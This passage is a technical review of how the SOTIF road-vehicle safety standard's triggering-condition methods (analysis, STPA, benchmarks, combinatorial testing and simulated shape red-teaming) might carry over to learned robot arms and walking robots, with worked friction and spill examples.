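# Triggering conditions for learned robot manipulation and walking under SOTIF (ISO 21448)

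## What SOTIF asks for and how learned robots differ from cars

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that a system causes while working as built. The term comes from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published in June 2022 to replace a publicly available specification from 2019. Much of the work under the standard is finding triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a fault-free system behaves dangerously. Robots that handle objects or walk under learned control have the same problem, but a camera does not show some of the conditions that matter most for them, such as the weight of a closed container or the grip of a wet floor.

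### Danger without a fault

The older car standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a software bug. It assumes that the intended function is safe and that danger comes from departing from it. ISO lists three ways a system with no such malfunction can still be dangerous. It may be unable to perceive its surroundings correctly, it may lack robustness when sensor inputs or the environment vary, or its decision algorithm may do something people did not expect. ISO adds that these factors are especially relevant to machine learning. A trained network with no software bugs can still give a bad output for an input unlike its training data.

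ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO distinguishes this from a fault because the two call for different measures. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in the description of what the system should do. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, and ISO's examples are limited computing performance, sensor range and actuation.

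An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific circumstance in a scenario that sets off a "system reaction" that contributes to hazardous behaviour or to the system's inability to prevent or catch foreseeable misuse. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give a simple example. A car uses radar to help keep its lane and distance, but the radar's field of view is too narrow for bends. The system works as intended on a straight road. On a curve, the radar is late to detect a slower car ahead in the same lane, so the system brakes late and the cars collide, even though nothing has broken. The narrow field of view is the insufficiency, the slow car on the curve is the triggering condition, and the late braking is the hazardous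 behaviour.

The behaviour hurts someone only if the scenario also contains conditions in which it can do damage and the people involved fail to gain control, for instance because the driver does not brake in time. Late braking on an empty road, for example, does no damage. ISO therefore separates the hazard, a potential source of harm, from the harm itself.

Whether an error is hazardous also depends on its size and duration. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out that a car that brakes slightly too gently may overshoot its stopping point but still stop well short of the vehicle in front. One missed detection is usually harmless because the car can brake harder a moment later, but repeatedly missing the same obstacle leaves no time to recover. They propose that engineers describe hazardous errors as patterns over time instead of single events.

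*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds the terms "hazardous behaviour", "scenario" and "hazardous event" ambiguous, the last because ISO shows it in diagrams without explicitly defining it. Writers also disagree about whether a triggering condition must be external to the vehicle. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) compares ISO's definition with a narrower one from the literature that requires this. ISO's notes are broader, allowing a scene to include aspects of the vehicle itself, such as tyre pressure, and several conditions to build up gradually before the hazardous behaviour appears. The difference hardly matters for the radar on the curve, but it determines whether a robot's partial loss of balance can count as a triggering condition.

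### The four scenario areas

ISO sorts scenarios by two questions: whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Suppose the developers of the radar car have tested it only on straight roads. The slow car on the curve is already hazardous, but nobody knows it, so the scenario belongs to area 3. Then a test driver follows a lorry round a bend and notices that the car brakes late, which moves the scenario to area 2. The risk is unchanged, but the engineers can now estimate it and act on it. They might fit a wider-angle radar, make the car slow down before bends, or exclude such roads from the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. If a redesigned car brakes in time, the scenario moves to area 1.

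The number of scenarios that leave area 3 is an unreliable measure of progress. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) warns that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and does not directly measure risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm is. Finding a hundred rare scenarios may therefore matter less than finding one common one. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard also doesn't provide a way to measure how much of area 3 is left.

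### What the clauses require

The search for triggering conditions begins in clause 7. Developers must search systematically for potential functional insufficiencies and the conditions that activate them, then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. The methods ISO suggests include analysing requirements, the operational design domain, use cases and accident records. Clause 7.3.2 concerns planning algorithms, and clause 7.3.3 covers both sensors and actuators. The actuators are easy to overlook because most published SOTIF work is about perception. If the response is not acceptable, developers go back and change the design under clause 8.

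For known scenarios, Clause 10 calls for verification of sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system, and for evidence that the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios is not unreasonable.

Clause 11 sets the harder task of showing, "with sufficient confidence", that the risk from *unknown* hazardous scenarios also meets the acceptance criteria. ISO offers 16 methods for this, including exploring real-world scenarios, testing a fleet over long periods, and varying scenario parameters systematically or at random.

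How much testing is enough depends on an acceptable failure rate fixed beforehand. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through ISO's example of an emergency brake that fires for no reason. Dividing the distance *M* that all vehicles drive in a year by the number *A* of rear-end collisions in that year gives *B* = *M*/*A*, the average distance between such collisions. The brake should not fire wrongly more often than once in that distance. The example assumes that wrong firings occur independently and at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. A system whose true rate was exactly one per *B* kilometres would then drive τ kilometres without a wrong firing with probability e^(−τ/*B*). To claim a lower rate with 95% confidence, the developers need about 3*B* kilometres without a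 wrong firing. It is hard to see what would correspond to *M* and *A* for a robot that unloads dishwashers.

Clause 13, new in the 2022 edition, covers the period after release. Before release, developers must define a process for monitoring the system in the field, since new hazards or triggering conditions may appear and traffic or its rules may change. Reichenbächer and colleagues mention emergency reactions and unexpected driver takeovers among the events that on-board recording can capture. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles (2024)* criticises the standard because ISO expects developers to work by repeated experiment, yet presumes that they can write specifications complete enough to reach acceptable risk before deployment.

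### Scope, and a second edition

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds, and not to robots. It covers functions that include electrical or electronic systems and whose safety depends on proper situational awareness from complex sensors and processing algorithms. It is intended especially for emergency intervention systems and driving automation from level 1 (driver assistance) to level 5 (full automation). It also covers foreseeable misuse, and operation or assistance by a remote user where this can lead to safety hazards. The remote-user provision is of some interest for robots, whose remote operators can also supply evidence about failures.

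ISO 21448 does not cover faults addressed by ISO 26262, cybersecurity threats or deliberate abuse of a feature. It also excludes hazards that come directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser sensor, and hazards such as fire or electric shock unless the intended function itself causes them.

ISO also does not intend the standard for existing functions that already have well-established and trusted verification and validation methods, such as dynamic stability control and airbags. Stability control keeps a car from skidding, and is probably the car function most similar to a walking robot keeping its balance with every step. The exemption rests on a long engineering record, which a newly trained walking controller does not have. By the same reasoning, anyone applying SOTIF to robots should not exempt such a controller.

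A second edition is in preparation. Work began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry for the working draft, also titled *Road vehicles*, lists 3 July 2026 as the start of the current drafting stage. The scope in that entry is unchanged from the 2022 edition and still covers only road vehicles.

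### How the robots learn

A policy is the function that turns a robot's observations into actions. In a conventional machine, engineers write it. Conrad and Schildbach could ask where each constraint in their car's trajectory planner might fall short, from the tyre force limits to the six-second prediction horizon. A learned policy consists of millions or billions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

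In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot's arm remotely, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and motions. Training then adjusts the policy until its outputs resemble the demonstrator's in the recorded situations. If every cup in the demonstrations was empty, the policy was not trained on full ones, and this gap may not be documented anywhere. A situation unlike those in the training data is called an out-of-distribution state.

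Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy tries actions, receives a score from a reward function and is adjusted to score higher. El Mabsout (2025), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, notes that such a controller can improve from experience alone, without a prior model of the system. Walking robots usually gain that experience in simulation, where falls do no damage, but the simulator gets some of the physics wrong. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, list mismatches in friction, motor dynamics, compliance (how far parts give under load) and delay. Engineers commonly respond by randomising these quantities during training, so that the policy cannot rely on any one value. *SHIELD* (2025), which presents a safety system for humanoids, describes even well-trained walking policies as robust but stochastic,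 so the same command can produce different motions.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction, such as "put the knife in the drawer", and outputs robot motions. Developers typically start with a model trained on large amounts of text and images, then train it further on robot demonstrations. One network handles perception, planning and control, which car software has traditionally kept separate. The wording of the instruction is an additional input that can cause errors.

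In *Embodied AI in Action*, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) report the view of a panel of automotive and robotics experts that cluttered workspaces, changing layouts and nearby people make it infeasible to list in advance every scenario these robots could face.

### What a camera cannot show

In most driving, touching anything other than the road is a failure. A robot that handles objects has to touch them to do its job, and the result depends on forces between the robot, the object and the surroundings. Engineers call this contact-rich manipulation.

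Suppose a robot holds a closed paint tin between two fingers, each pressing with a force *N*. Friction can support the tin's weight if 2μ*N* ≥ *mg*, where μ is the coefficient of friction, *m* the mass of the tin and *g* the acceleration of gravity. With 60 newtons per finger, an empty half-kilogram tin needs a coefficient of only 0.04, which almost any surface provides. A full seven-kilogram tin looks the same in a photograph but needs 0.57, which rubber fingertips may provide when dry but may not when wet. A walking robot has the same problem at its feet. A foot slips when the sideways force exceeds μ times the force pressing it down, and a thin film of water can change μ without much changing the image.

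Cars also depend on friction and mass, but their engineers can bound these quantities more easily. Conrad and Schildbach limit their car to road friction between 0.15 and 1.2, assume that its mass and centre of gravity lie within known ranges, and rule out trailers and roof racks. A separate module reports the friction, with an error margin, every 50 milliseconds. By contrast, a robot arm clearing a table picks up a new object of unknown mass every few seconds.

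Czarnecki and Kuwajima hold that a triggering condition must affect the system's input. For a car with a camera, they class road friction as something that influences whether bad braking ends in harm but does not affect what the camera receives. That is sensible for a perception error. Under the same rule, though, the slipperiness of the tin would not be a triggering condition for a robot that works by camera alone, even though it is the reason the tin falls. A robot with force or touch sensors may register the slip, but perhaps only once the tin is moving. ISO's definition does not require a triggering condition to act through the sensors, and ISO counts limited actuation among the performance insufficiencies, so friction could qualify. It still fits a little awkwardly, because the definition requires a "system reaction" and a policy that cannot feel a slip may carry on as before.

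With that wider reading, the causal chain carries over to the paint tin without much strain. The robot column is a constructed example.

| Link in the chain | Car with a narrow radar | Arm lifting a paint tin |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | Field of view too narrow for bends | Policy sets its grip by appearance alone |
| Triggering condition | Slower car ahead on a curve | Tin is full and wet |
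| Hazardous behaviour | Braking too late | Dropping a heavy load in mid-swing |
| Condition for harm | Too little distance left to stop | Someone's foot under the arm |
| Harm | Injury in a collision | Broken toes |

Robots also differ from cars in how safely they can stop. ISO expects an automated car that cannot finish its trip to reach a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces the risk, for example by pulling over to the roadside. Even for vehicles, the choice of fallback can itself be an insufficiency. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) argues that a remotely driven car has an insufficient specification if it simply brakes when its connection drops, because this invites a rear-end collision. Stopping a humanoid is harder because cutting its power makes it fall. Sun and colleagues therefore treat an emergency stop as a manoeuvre that may fail. For a robot in state *x*, they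 define the probability that a fixed fallback controller brings it to a stable standing pose within a set time, with no fall or forbidden collision on the way. They count the state as stoppable only if this probability reaches a chosen threshold, so whether an emergency stop is safe depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

### A failed task need not be hazardous

Most robot benchmarks report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot finished the task. SOTIF is concerned with hazardous behaviour, which a success rate doesn't measure. An arm that fails to grasp a sponge and an arm that drops a paint tin on someone's foot both count as failures, though only the second is hazardous. An arm that places a full paint tin on a shelf counts as a success even if it swings the tin close to a worker's head on the way.

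Unlike the success rate, Clause 6 of the standard separates failures that matter for safety from those that don't. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, developers may set a hazardous behaviour aside if each hazard that could follow from it is either generally controllable or causes no harm. Under this test, they can set aside the sponge but still have to consider the tin. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) argues that reliability becomes as important as task success once robots leave the laboratory, and lists missed grasps, unexpected contacts and worn actuators among the failures to expect. Any of these might be trivial or serious, depending on what the robot is holding and who is nearby.

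A test showing that a robot succeeds less often on a slippery table has identified only what ISO calls a *potential* triggering condition, one that has not yet been shown to be able to set off the relevant reaction. Much of the experimental evidence on learned robots is of this kind.

Engineers differ on how best to find a robot's actual triggering conditions. Some would derive them before any testing by analyzing the task, the hazards and the system's design. Others would search for them in simulation, where they can try thousands of combinations of objects, surfaces and instructions without injuring anyone. A third group puts more trust in operation, where failures and human interventions reveal conditions that no analyst or simulator had included. A fourth group holds that no list will ever be complete, and that limits on the robot's force, speed and contact should keep it from doing serious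 harm whatever the condition.

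## The case for deriving conditions by analysis before testing

Engineers can identify many triggering conditions before they have a robot to test. They know roughly how its cameras, gripper and motors work, what the task involves and whom the robot could hurt, so they can work out when it might do something dangerous even without a fault. The main advantage of this list is that other people can check it. A reviewer can ask why it includes wet floors but not loose rugs, trace each entry to a hazard, and hand the entries to a test team. For example, Conrad and Schildbach reviewed the conditions in an earlier analysis of a lane-keeping system and concluded that some did not seem to be triggering conditions as ISO defines them.

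A derived list can also include conditions that have not occurred in any test. Suppose a dangerous circumstance arises once in 100,000 handovers. By the Poisson reasoning that ISO applies to emergency brakes, a team would need about 300,000 handovers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An analyst could identify it without running any. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) analyses an automated motorway-driving system for the US road safety agency without simulation or testing. It identifies 59 potential triggers in the system's limits and 22 in foreseeable misuse.

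To prompt ideas, they compiled 210 scenario variables, partly from the coding manuals of a national database of fatal crashes. They used these to identify a condition that few test drives would meet. Where lane markings are missing, the system may follow the car ahead, even if that car is swerving. They also noted that a camera may not detect wind or black ice, and suggested comparing the car's planned path with its actual one. The same check might help a walking robot on a wet floor. However, learned household robots are too new to have decades of accident records.

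### Linking a source to its effect

In engineering, an ontology is a structured vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and their relations. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) built one ontology for things that can disturb a vehicle's perception and another for the stages of perception. They describe each triggering condition by its source, the stage it affects and its effect on that stage. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the source was a white lorry trailer against a bright sky, the affected stage was the extraction of features from the camera image, and the effect was a missed detection.

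The sources include objects the vehicle must react to (such as pedestrians), things it should ignore (such as leaves), and conditions that alter the whole scene (such as rain). Analysts compare each property of a source with each property of a stage, assuming the worst plausible value. For an obstacle in front of a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, a very dark surface gets the heaviest mark for its effect on the strength of the returning signal and a light mark for its effect on the number of returning points. Sources can also combine to produce compound conditions, such as rainwater that makes a road reflect the sun. The analysts then rate each condition's probability and criticality on four-step scales to decide which conditions matter most.

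Xing and colleagues applied the method to their own automated road sweeper, a slow vehicle with one camera and two lidars. Seven sources yielded 87 potential conditions. The team staged 20 that they considered typical, using real objects on a campus road.

| Result | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 | Water droplets on the lidar |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 | Pedestrian on a skateboard |
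| Hesitant braking | 5 | Pedestrian whose umbrella hides their head |
| Unintended but harmless behaviour | 2 | Billboard with a picture of a person |
| No effect reported | 5 | Street lamp behind a pedestrian at night |

Of the 20 conditions tested, 15 changed the vehicle's behaviour. The abstract mentions only eight because it counts just the near-collisions and risky behaviour, which is the more relevant figure for SOTIF. Either result is good for a list derived by analysis, but neither is much evidence about the other 67 conditions, since the team did not pick its 20 at random. The tests also revealed a design weakness, because the sweeper had no effective way to detect leaves covering its camera and drove on normally.

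The method works best for stages that physics can describe. Xing and colleagues could reason about how droplets bend a laser beam, but they considered theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical, so they looked at which visible features an object might lose. A vision-language-action model is harder to analyze because it has no separate stages. Analysts could still divide the physical task into stages such as reaching, gripping, lifting, carrying and releasing. Friction would then affect gripping and mass would affect lifting, though neither has an obvious place in an ontology of perception.

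### Working back from harm with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works backwards. It treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some context. It can therefore find dangers in the way parts interact, even if each part works as designed. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, adapted the method to find triggering conditions for a driverless car. Their version has five steps:

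1. Identify the losses and hazards. They chose one hazard, a car coming too close to a pedestrian.
2. Draw the control structure, with its sensors, controllers, actuators and the signals between them.
3. Find unsafe commands by applying four guidewords to each command: not given, given wrongly, given too early or too late, and given for too long or too short a time.
4. Describe loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about and lead to harm.
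5. Describe the circumstances that could set off each scenario, and the functional insufficiency that connects the two.

They first specified two hazardous behaviours: the car fails to stop for someone in its lane, or it leaves its lane towards someone nearby. Applying the guidewords then gave 14 unsafe commands. They set aside two that involved errors by a remote operator, and the other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. They discarded 48 scenarios, mainly ones that began with faults such as a failed control unit, and linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions. In one scenario, the car reacts too late to a person because its perception system supplies wrong information. The triggering condition is a low sun, and the insufficiency is the sensors' poor performance in glare.

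Some conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios to as many as 14 conditions. Because these links are recorded, an engineer who fits a camera less affected by glare can look up every scenario involving a low sun and retest it.

STPA does not identify hazards, so the analysts have to supply them. Graubohm and colleagues warn that if the analysts overlook a hazardous behaviour, they will also miss every command and scenario that would have followed from it. They defend STPA against the criticism that it gives so little guidance that it turns into haphazard brainstorming. They argue that it is more systematic because the analysts look for the causes of specific unsafe commands and depend less on one person's experience. This is convincing for the guidewords, which remind analysts that a command can come too late, but less so for the last step, where analysts still have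 to think of causes such as low sun. Graubohm and colleagues accept that it remains unclear how to check an analysis for thoroughness, or how well the method scales.

### Confirming a condition and finding its threshold

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* describes one way to test whether a potential triggering condition on the list is an actual one. Engineers first translate the condition into limits on measurable quantities. Heavy snow, for example, means visibility of at most 500 metres, a reduction factor of 0.8 on road friction, and light between 1 and 2,000 lux. Night means light below 1 lux, so if it snows at night the two light limits conflict, and the stricter one, below 1 lux, applies. The engineers then run the system without the condition to measure its nominal performance, and again with it. If the condition makes a relevant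 difference, it is a triggering condition, and the engineers can vary the quantity to find the threshold at which it starts to matter.

Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, give a worked example for a mobile test platform that brakes for obstacles. Each row of their analysis sheet contains a condition with a numerical limit, its cause, its consequence, and ratings for severity and exposure. One condition is rain above 7.6 millimetres an hour, which could lengthen the braking distance until the robot hits the obstacle. The robot calculates the distance it must keep as

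*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b*

where *v* is its speed, *ρ* its response time, *a* the most it could accelerate during that time and *b* its braking deceleration. With their values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², this is about 40 metres.

The formula gives a threshold before any wet-road test. On level ground, a robot's tyres can slow it at 5 m/s² only if the coefficient of friction is at least 5/9.81, or about 0.51. If the coefficient falls to 0.41, the robot can brake at only 4 m/s² and may need 46 metres to stop. Rain matters here only through its effect on the surface, so friction is the quantity to measure. In a first round, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues add one condition at a time to identify the cause of any hazard.

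A single comparison is not enough with a learned policy, because the same command can produce different motions. If a robot spills 2% of drinks normally and 10% when the mug is wet, 20 handovers of each kind will produce on average 0.4 and 2 spills, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nominal performance must also be acceptable, because the comparison would not reveal a problem if the robot spilled half the drinks whether or not the mug was wet.

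### Handing over a mug of hot water

The same steps work for a robot that hands someone a mug of hot water. The hazard is hot water reaching someone's skin, and one command to examine is "open the gripper". If the robot does not give the command, the recipient may tug at the mug and spill it. If it gives the command when nobody is holding the mug, the mug falls. If it gives the command too early in the handover, the recipient does not yet have the mug's weight. The duration guideword suits continuous commands better, such as braking the arm. The following table gives constructed examples of conditions that such an analysis might produce.

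| Potential condition | Suspected insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour | Measurable quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug is nearly full | Policy does not adapt its motion to the water level | Accelerating until water slops out | Gap between water and rim (mm) |
| Outside of the mug is wet | Policy sets its grip by appearance | Letting the mug slip in mid-air | Coefficient of friction |
| Recipient has a weak grip | Policy times the release by hand position alone | Letting go too early | Weight the recipient bears at release (N) |
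| Child runs past | Emergency stop takes no account of the load | Stopping so sharply that water spills | Deceleration (m/s²) |
| Steam clouds the wrist camera | Policy misjudges where the hand is | Pushing the mug into the fingers | Position error (mm) |

Basic physics gives a starting estimate of the threshold for the first row. When a mug of inner radius *r* accelerates steadily sideways at *a*, the water rises at one wall by about *ra*/*g*. With a radius of 40 millimetres and a gap of 10 millimetres below the rim, the water reaches the rim at roughly 2.5 m/s². A sudden start or stop can make the water rise about twice as far, so the limit may be nearer 1.2 m/s². A test team could begin with a half-full mug and reduce the gap in steps. The table omits water temperature because it hardly affects whether the robot spills, although it largely determines how severely a spill injures someone.

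*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to automate this kind of reasoning. It splits an instruction, such as delivering hot soup while a child plays, into its elements and looks up each one in a set of rules written by experts. Many of these rules are numerical. For example, a wet floor has a coefficient of friction below 0.3, and a child can accelerate sideways at more than 2 m/s² within 0.3 seconds. The model then describes how up to three factors could combine to cause harm. When it combines two, its prompt requires that removing either one would make the accident impossible.

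In the soup example, the child runs in front of the robot, and the robot's emergency stop throws hot soup over the child. The protective reaction causes the injury even though nothing has broken. The system therefore proposes limiting the robot's deceleration when it carries something hot.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios in this way. Three people rated a sample without knowing which method had produced each scenario. For uncovering rare risks, they gave ARGOS 7.26 out of 10, compared with 6.43 for a language model without the rules and 5.29 for one told to reason step by step. A language model judge scored scenarios about 1.5 points higher than the people did. These scores measure how good the scenarios look to a reader. Chen and colleagues report no trials on a robot, so all 365 scenarios remain unconfirmed.

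ARGOS draws on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, not on ISO 21448. No published SOTIF analysis appears to cover robot manipulation or legged walking. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) comes closest, linking triggering conditions such as clutter, occlusion and narrow passages to simulated layouts for a navigation system. If a layout makes the system violate its safety boundaries, the framework flags an area 3 scenario. But navigation mostly means avoiding contact, so this work does not deal with grip, loads or footing. Wan's master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025), finds that even for cars, no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. The case for using analysis on robots that handle objects or walk therefore rests mainly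 on its record with cars.

### Turning a list into tests

Robot benchmarks already test policies against lists of conditions, but their designers do not usually derive these conditions from hazards. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark with 19 perturbations, or deliberate changes, and 28 tasks for one or two robot arms. Eleven perturbations alter what the cameras see, such as colours, textures, lighting, distracting objects and camera position. Four alter the instruction, three alter the size or starting positions of objects, and the last combines the others.

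They compared the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a small model that learned only from the benchmark's demonstrations, with π0.5, a vision-language-action model with extensive earlier training. Each learned from 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task. A full evaluation takes 200 attempts for every pairing of task and perturbation, or 106,400 for each kind of policy, which is practical only in simulation.

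ACT and π0.5 had different weaknesses. Visual changes reduced ACT's success rate by an average of 28.6% with one arm and 29.1% with two, but π0.5's by only 7.7% and 9.9%. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning barely affected ACT, probably because ACT ignores the instruction, but reduced π0.5's success rate by 19.2% and 24.0%. Both did much worse when objects started in random positions, especially with two arms, where success rates fell by 40.9% for ACT and 51.4% for π0.5. Triggering conditions therefore depend on the policy, and those that engineers have confirmed for one policy are only candidates for another.

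Larger objects often made a task easier. A bigger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. "Object size" alone is therefore too vague for a list of triggering conditions, and the entry should also give a direction and a threshold.

Morgan and colleagues repeated five tasks on a real arm with an ACT policy, under normal conditions and six of the perturbations, making 20 attempts at each. Success in simulation only moderately predicted success on the real arm (*R*² = 0.49). Simulation predicted the relative effect of a perturbation better. When they expressed each result as a share of normal performance, the simulated and real results differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. This is encouraging for engineers who want to use simulation to decide which conditions to test first.

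The benchmark is weaker as evidence about safety. Even without perturbations, average success ranged from 12.6% to 44.5%, so nominal performance would be a poor reference for a SOTIF test. A failed attempt is also not necessarily hazardous. The perturbations do not include changes in friction or mass. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not capture uncertain friction, the way parts give under load, or surfaces that alternately stick and slip.

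### Combinations

Czarnecki and Kuwajima define a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions, but most tests change only one condition at a time. If a test changes everything at once and the robot fails, nobody can tell which changes were responsible. Combined changes can also be easier than a single change, as they were in one pushing experiment.

Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, or about 210 million attempts at 200 attempts per combination. Engineers can run far fewer tests by covering only pairs, so that every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. For five factors, a standard design called an orthogonal array does this in 16 tests. The other five factors can each copy the level of one of the first five in these tests, which leaves out only the pairs in which a factor and its copy have different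 levels. Another 12 tests cover those pairs by setting the first five factors to one level and their copies to another, for a total of 28.

The 28 tests cannot cover every three-factor combination of settings. Ten factors form 120 groups of three, and each group has 64 possible combinations, for a total of 7,680. Each test covers 120 of these combinations, so 28 tests cover at most 3,360, fewer than half.

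Testing every pair of conditions might miss a failure that requires three. Suppose a mug has a mass of 0.35 kg empty and 0.65 kg full, and a robot presses it between two fingers with 20 newtons each, or 10 if it looks delicate. The coefficient of friction is 0.5 when the mug is dry and 0.25 when it is wet. A full mug weighs 6.4 newtons. If it is either wet or delicate-looking, but not both, friction can support 10 newtons and the grip holds. If the mug is wet and delicate-looking but empty, friction can support 5 newtons and the mug weighs only 3.4, so the grip also holds. A mug that meets all three conditions slips, because friction can support only 5 of its 6.4 newtons.

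Analysis can identify some combinations of conditions without testing every one. The formula for grip, for example, shows that friction, force and mass act together, so engineers can add that combination to the tests directly. Analysis works less well when the failure comes from the network. No formula predicts that a policy will misplace its fingers when the tablecloth is striped, the lamp is yellow and the camera has moved slightly, so such combinations have to be found by automated search or by chance.

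Few people who use these methods claim that their lists are complete. The experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed thought it unlikely that developers could ever identify every unknown hazardous scenario. Adee and Gansch (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, therefore propose using data to extend a list. Experts draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of how conditions influence perception, and a computer learns the probabilities from recorded driving. The experts then examine scenes selected with the help of a statistical test, add any new conditions they find to the network, and test it again. For a robot that carries mugs, the recordings would need to include forces and slips as well as images.

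## The case for searching in simulation

When analysis cannot predict how a trained network will fail, a computer can search for failures in simulation by trial and error, using each result to choose the next test. If the policy struggles with a slightly dented paint tin, the search can try deeper dents, then dents in other places. This is a form of red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a policy fail.

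The main argument for searching in simulation is that the policy's own failures guide the search, so the results depend less on which conditions people thought to list. An analyst might list "unusual shape" as a condition for a robot that plugs in USB connectors, but is unlikely to guess which bulge in the housing makes the plug twist in the gripper. Researchers also search over the terrain under walking robots and the wording of instructions, but the examples below change the shape of an object or the layout of a scene.

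### Deforming an object until the robot fails

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for small changes in an object's shape that make a trained policy fail. Their method needs only a simulator that can run the policy and measure how often it succeeds, without access to the policy's inner workings.

The simulator represents the object as a mesh, a surface of small triangles. The search moves some corners of the triangles, called handle points, and keeps others, called anchor points, fixed. On a USB plug, for example, anchors preserve the shape of the metal connector while handles elsewhere on the plug move. A person or a vision-language model can choose the handles. The model receives images of the object from four sides with 25 numbered points, proposes groups of points to move, and ranks the groups by how realistic the new shapes would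 be and how likely they are to cause failure.

The method bends the surrounding surface along with the handles, because moving a few points on their own would leave spikes. It gives each triangle a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how to stretch and turn it, and solves for the corner positions that best fit all the matrices while the anchors stay fixed. It adjusts the matrices until the handles are close to their targets. A search needs hundreds of these deformations, and each takes about 22 seconds.

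The search itself is a loop:

1. Create a population of candidates, each a random set of handle movements.
2. Alter a random subset of the movements in each candidate and build the deformed objects.
3. Run the policy on every object from many random starting poses and record its success rate.
4. Keep the candidates with the lowest success rates, copy them to refill the population, and return to step 2.

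Changing only some of the handles each time lets the search refine a promising shape without spoiling the rest of it. Goel and colleagues call the resulting shapes CrashShapes.

They applied the method to grasping 22 household objects, opening a drawer and inserting a USB plug. They report the relative fall in success for the worst shape, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. The average fall ranged from 62% to 99%, depending on the task, the policy and whether people or a vision-language model chose the handles. When they limited how far the handles could move on average, success still fell by 43% to 61%. The model's handles were better than people's for grasping, but much worse for the drawer.

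In the grasping task, the guided search was only modestly better than random changes to the same handles. It reduced success by 76%, compared with 65% for random changes. It also took an average of 7.3 rounds, rather than 10, to halve the success rate.

Goel and colleagues then printed four of the shapes in plastic and tested them on real arms, with 40 attempts for each plug shape and 20 for each household object.

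| Object | Success with original shape | Success with CrashShape | Success with CrashShape after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| USB plug, second shape | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | Not tested |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | Not tested |

The simulator's predictions for the two plugs, 25% and 45%, were close. For the last column, the researchers retrained a separate copy of the policy on each plug shape together with the original plug, entirely in simulation. Retraining lowered simulated success with the original plug in one case, from 96% to 87.5% for the first copy. Of the new shapes, each copy was tested only on the one it had been trained on. A second search against the retrained policies would better test whether the weakness had gone or had moved to another shape.

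A CrashShape is an example of a SOTIF triggering condition, but it does not describe the condition. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain why a shape causes failure. To write an entry such as "housing more than 2 mm wider at the grip", an engineer still has to vary the shape's features one at a time and find the threshold.

### Language models that propose scenarios

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, an October 2026 paper from a University of York team, tries to get the description along with the failure. Its test robot must visit numbered tiles in order along the wall of a circular room, using seven lidar beams to sense obstacles on the floor.

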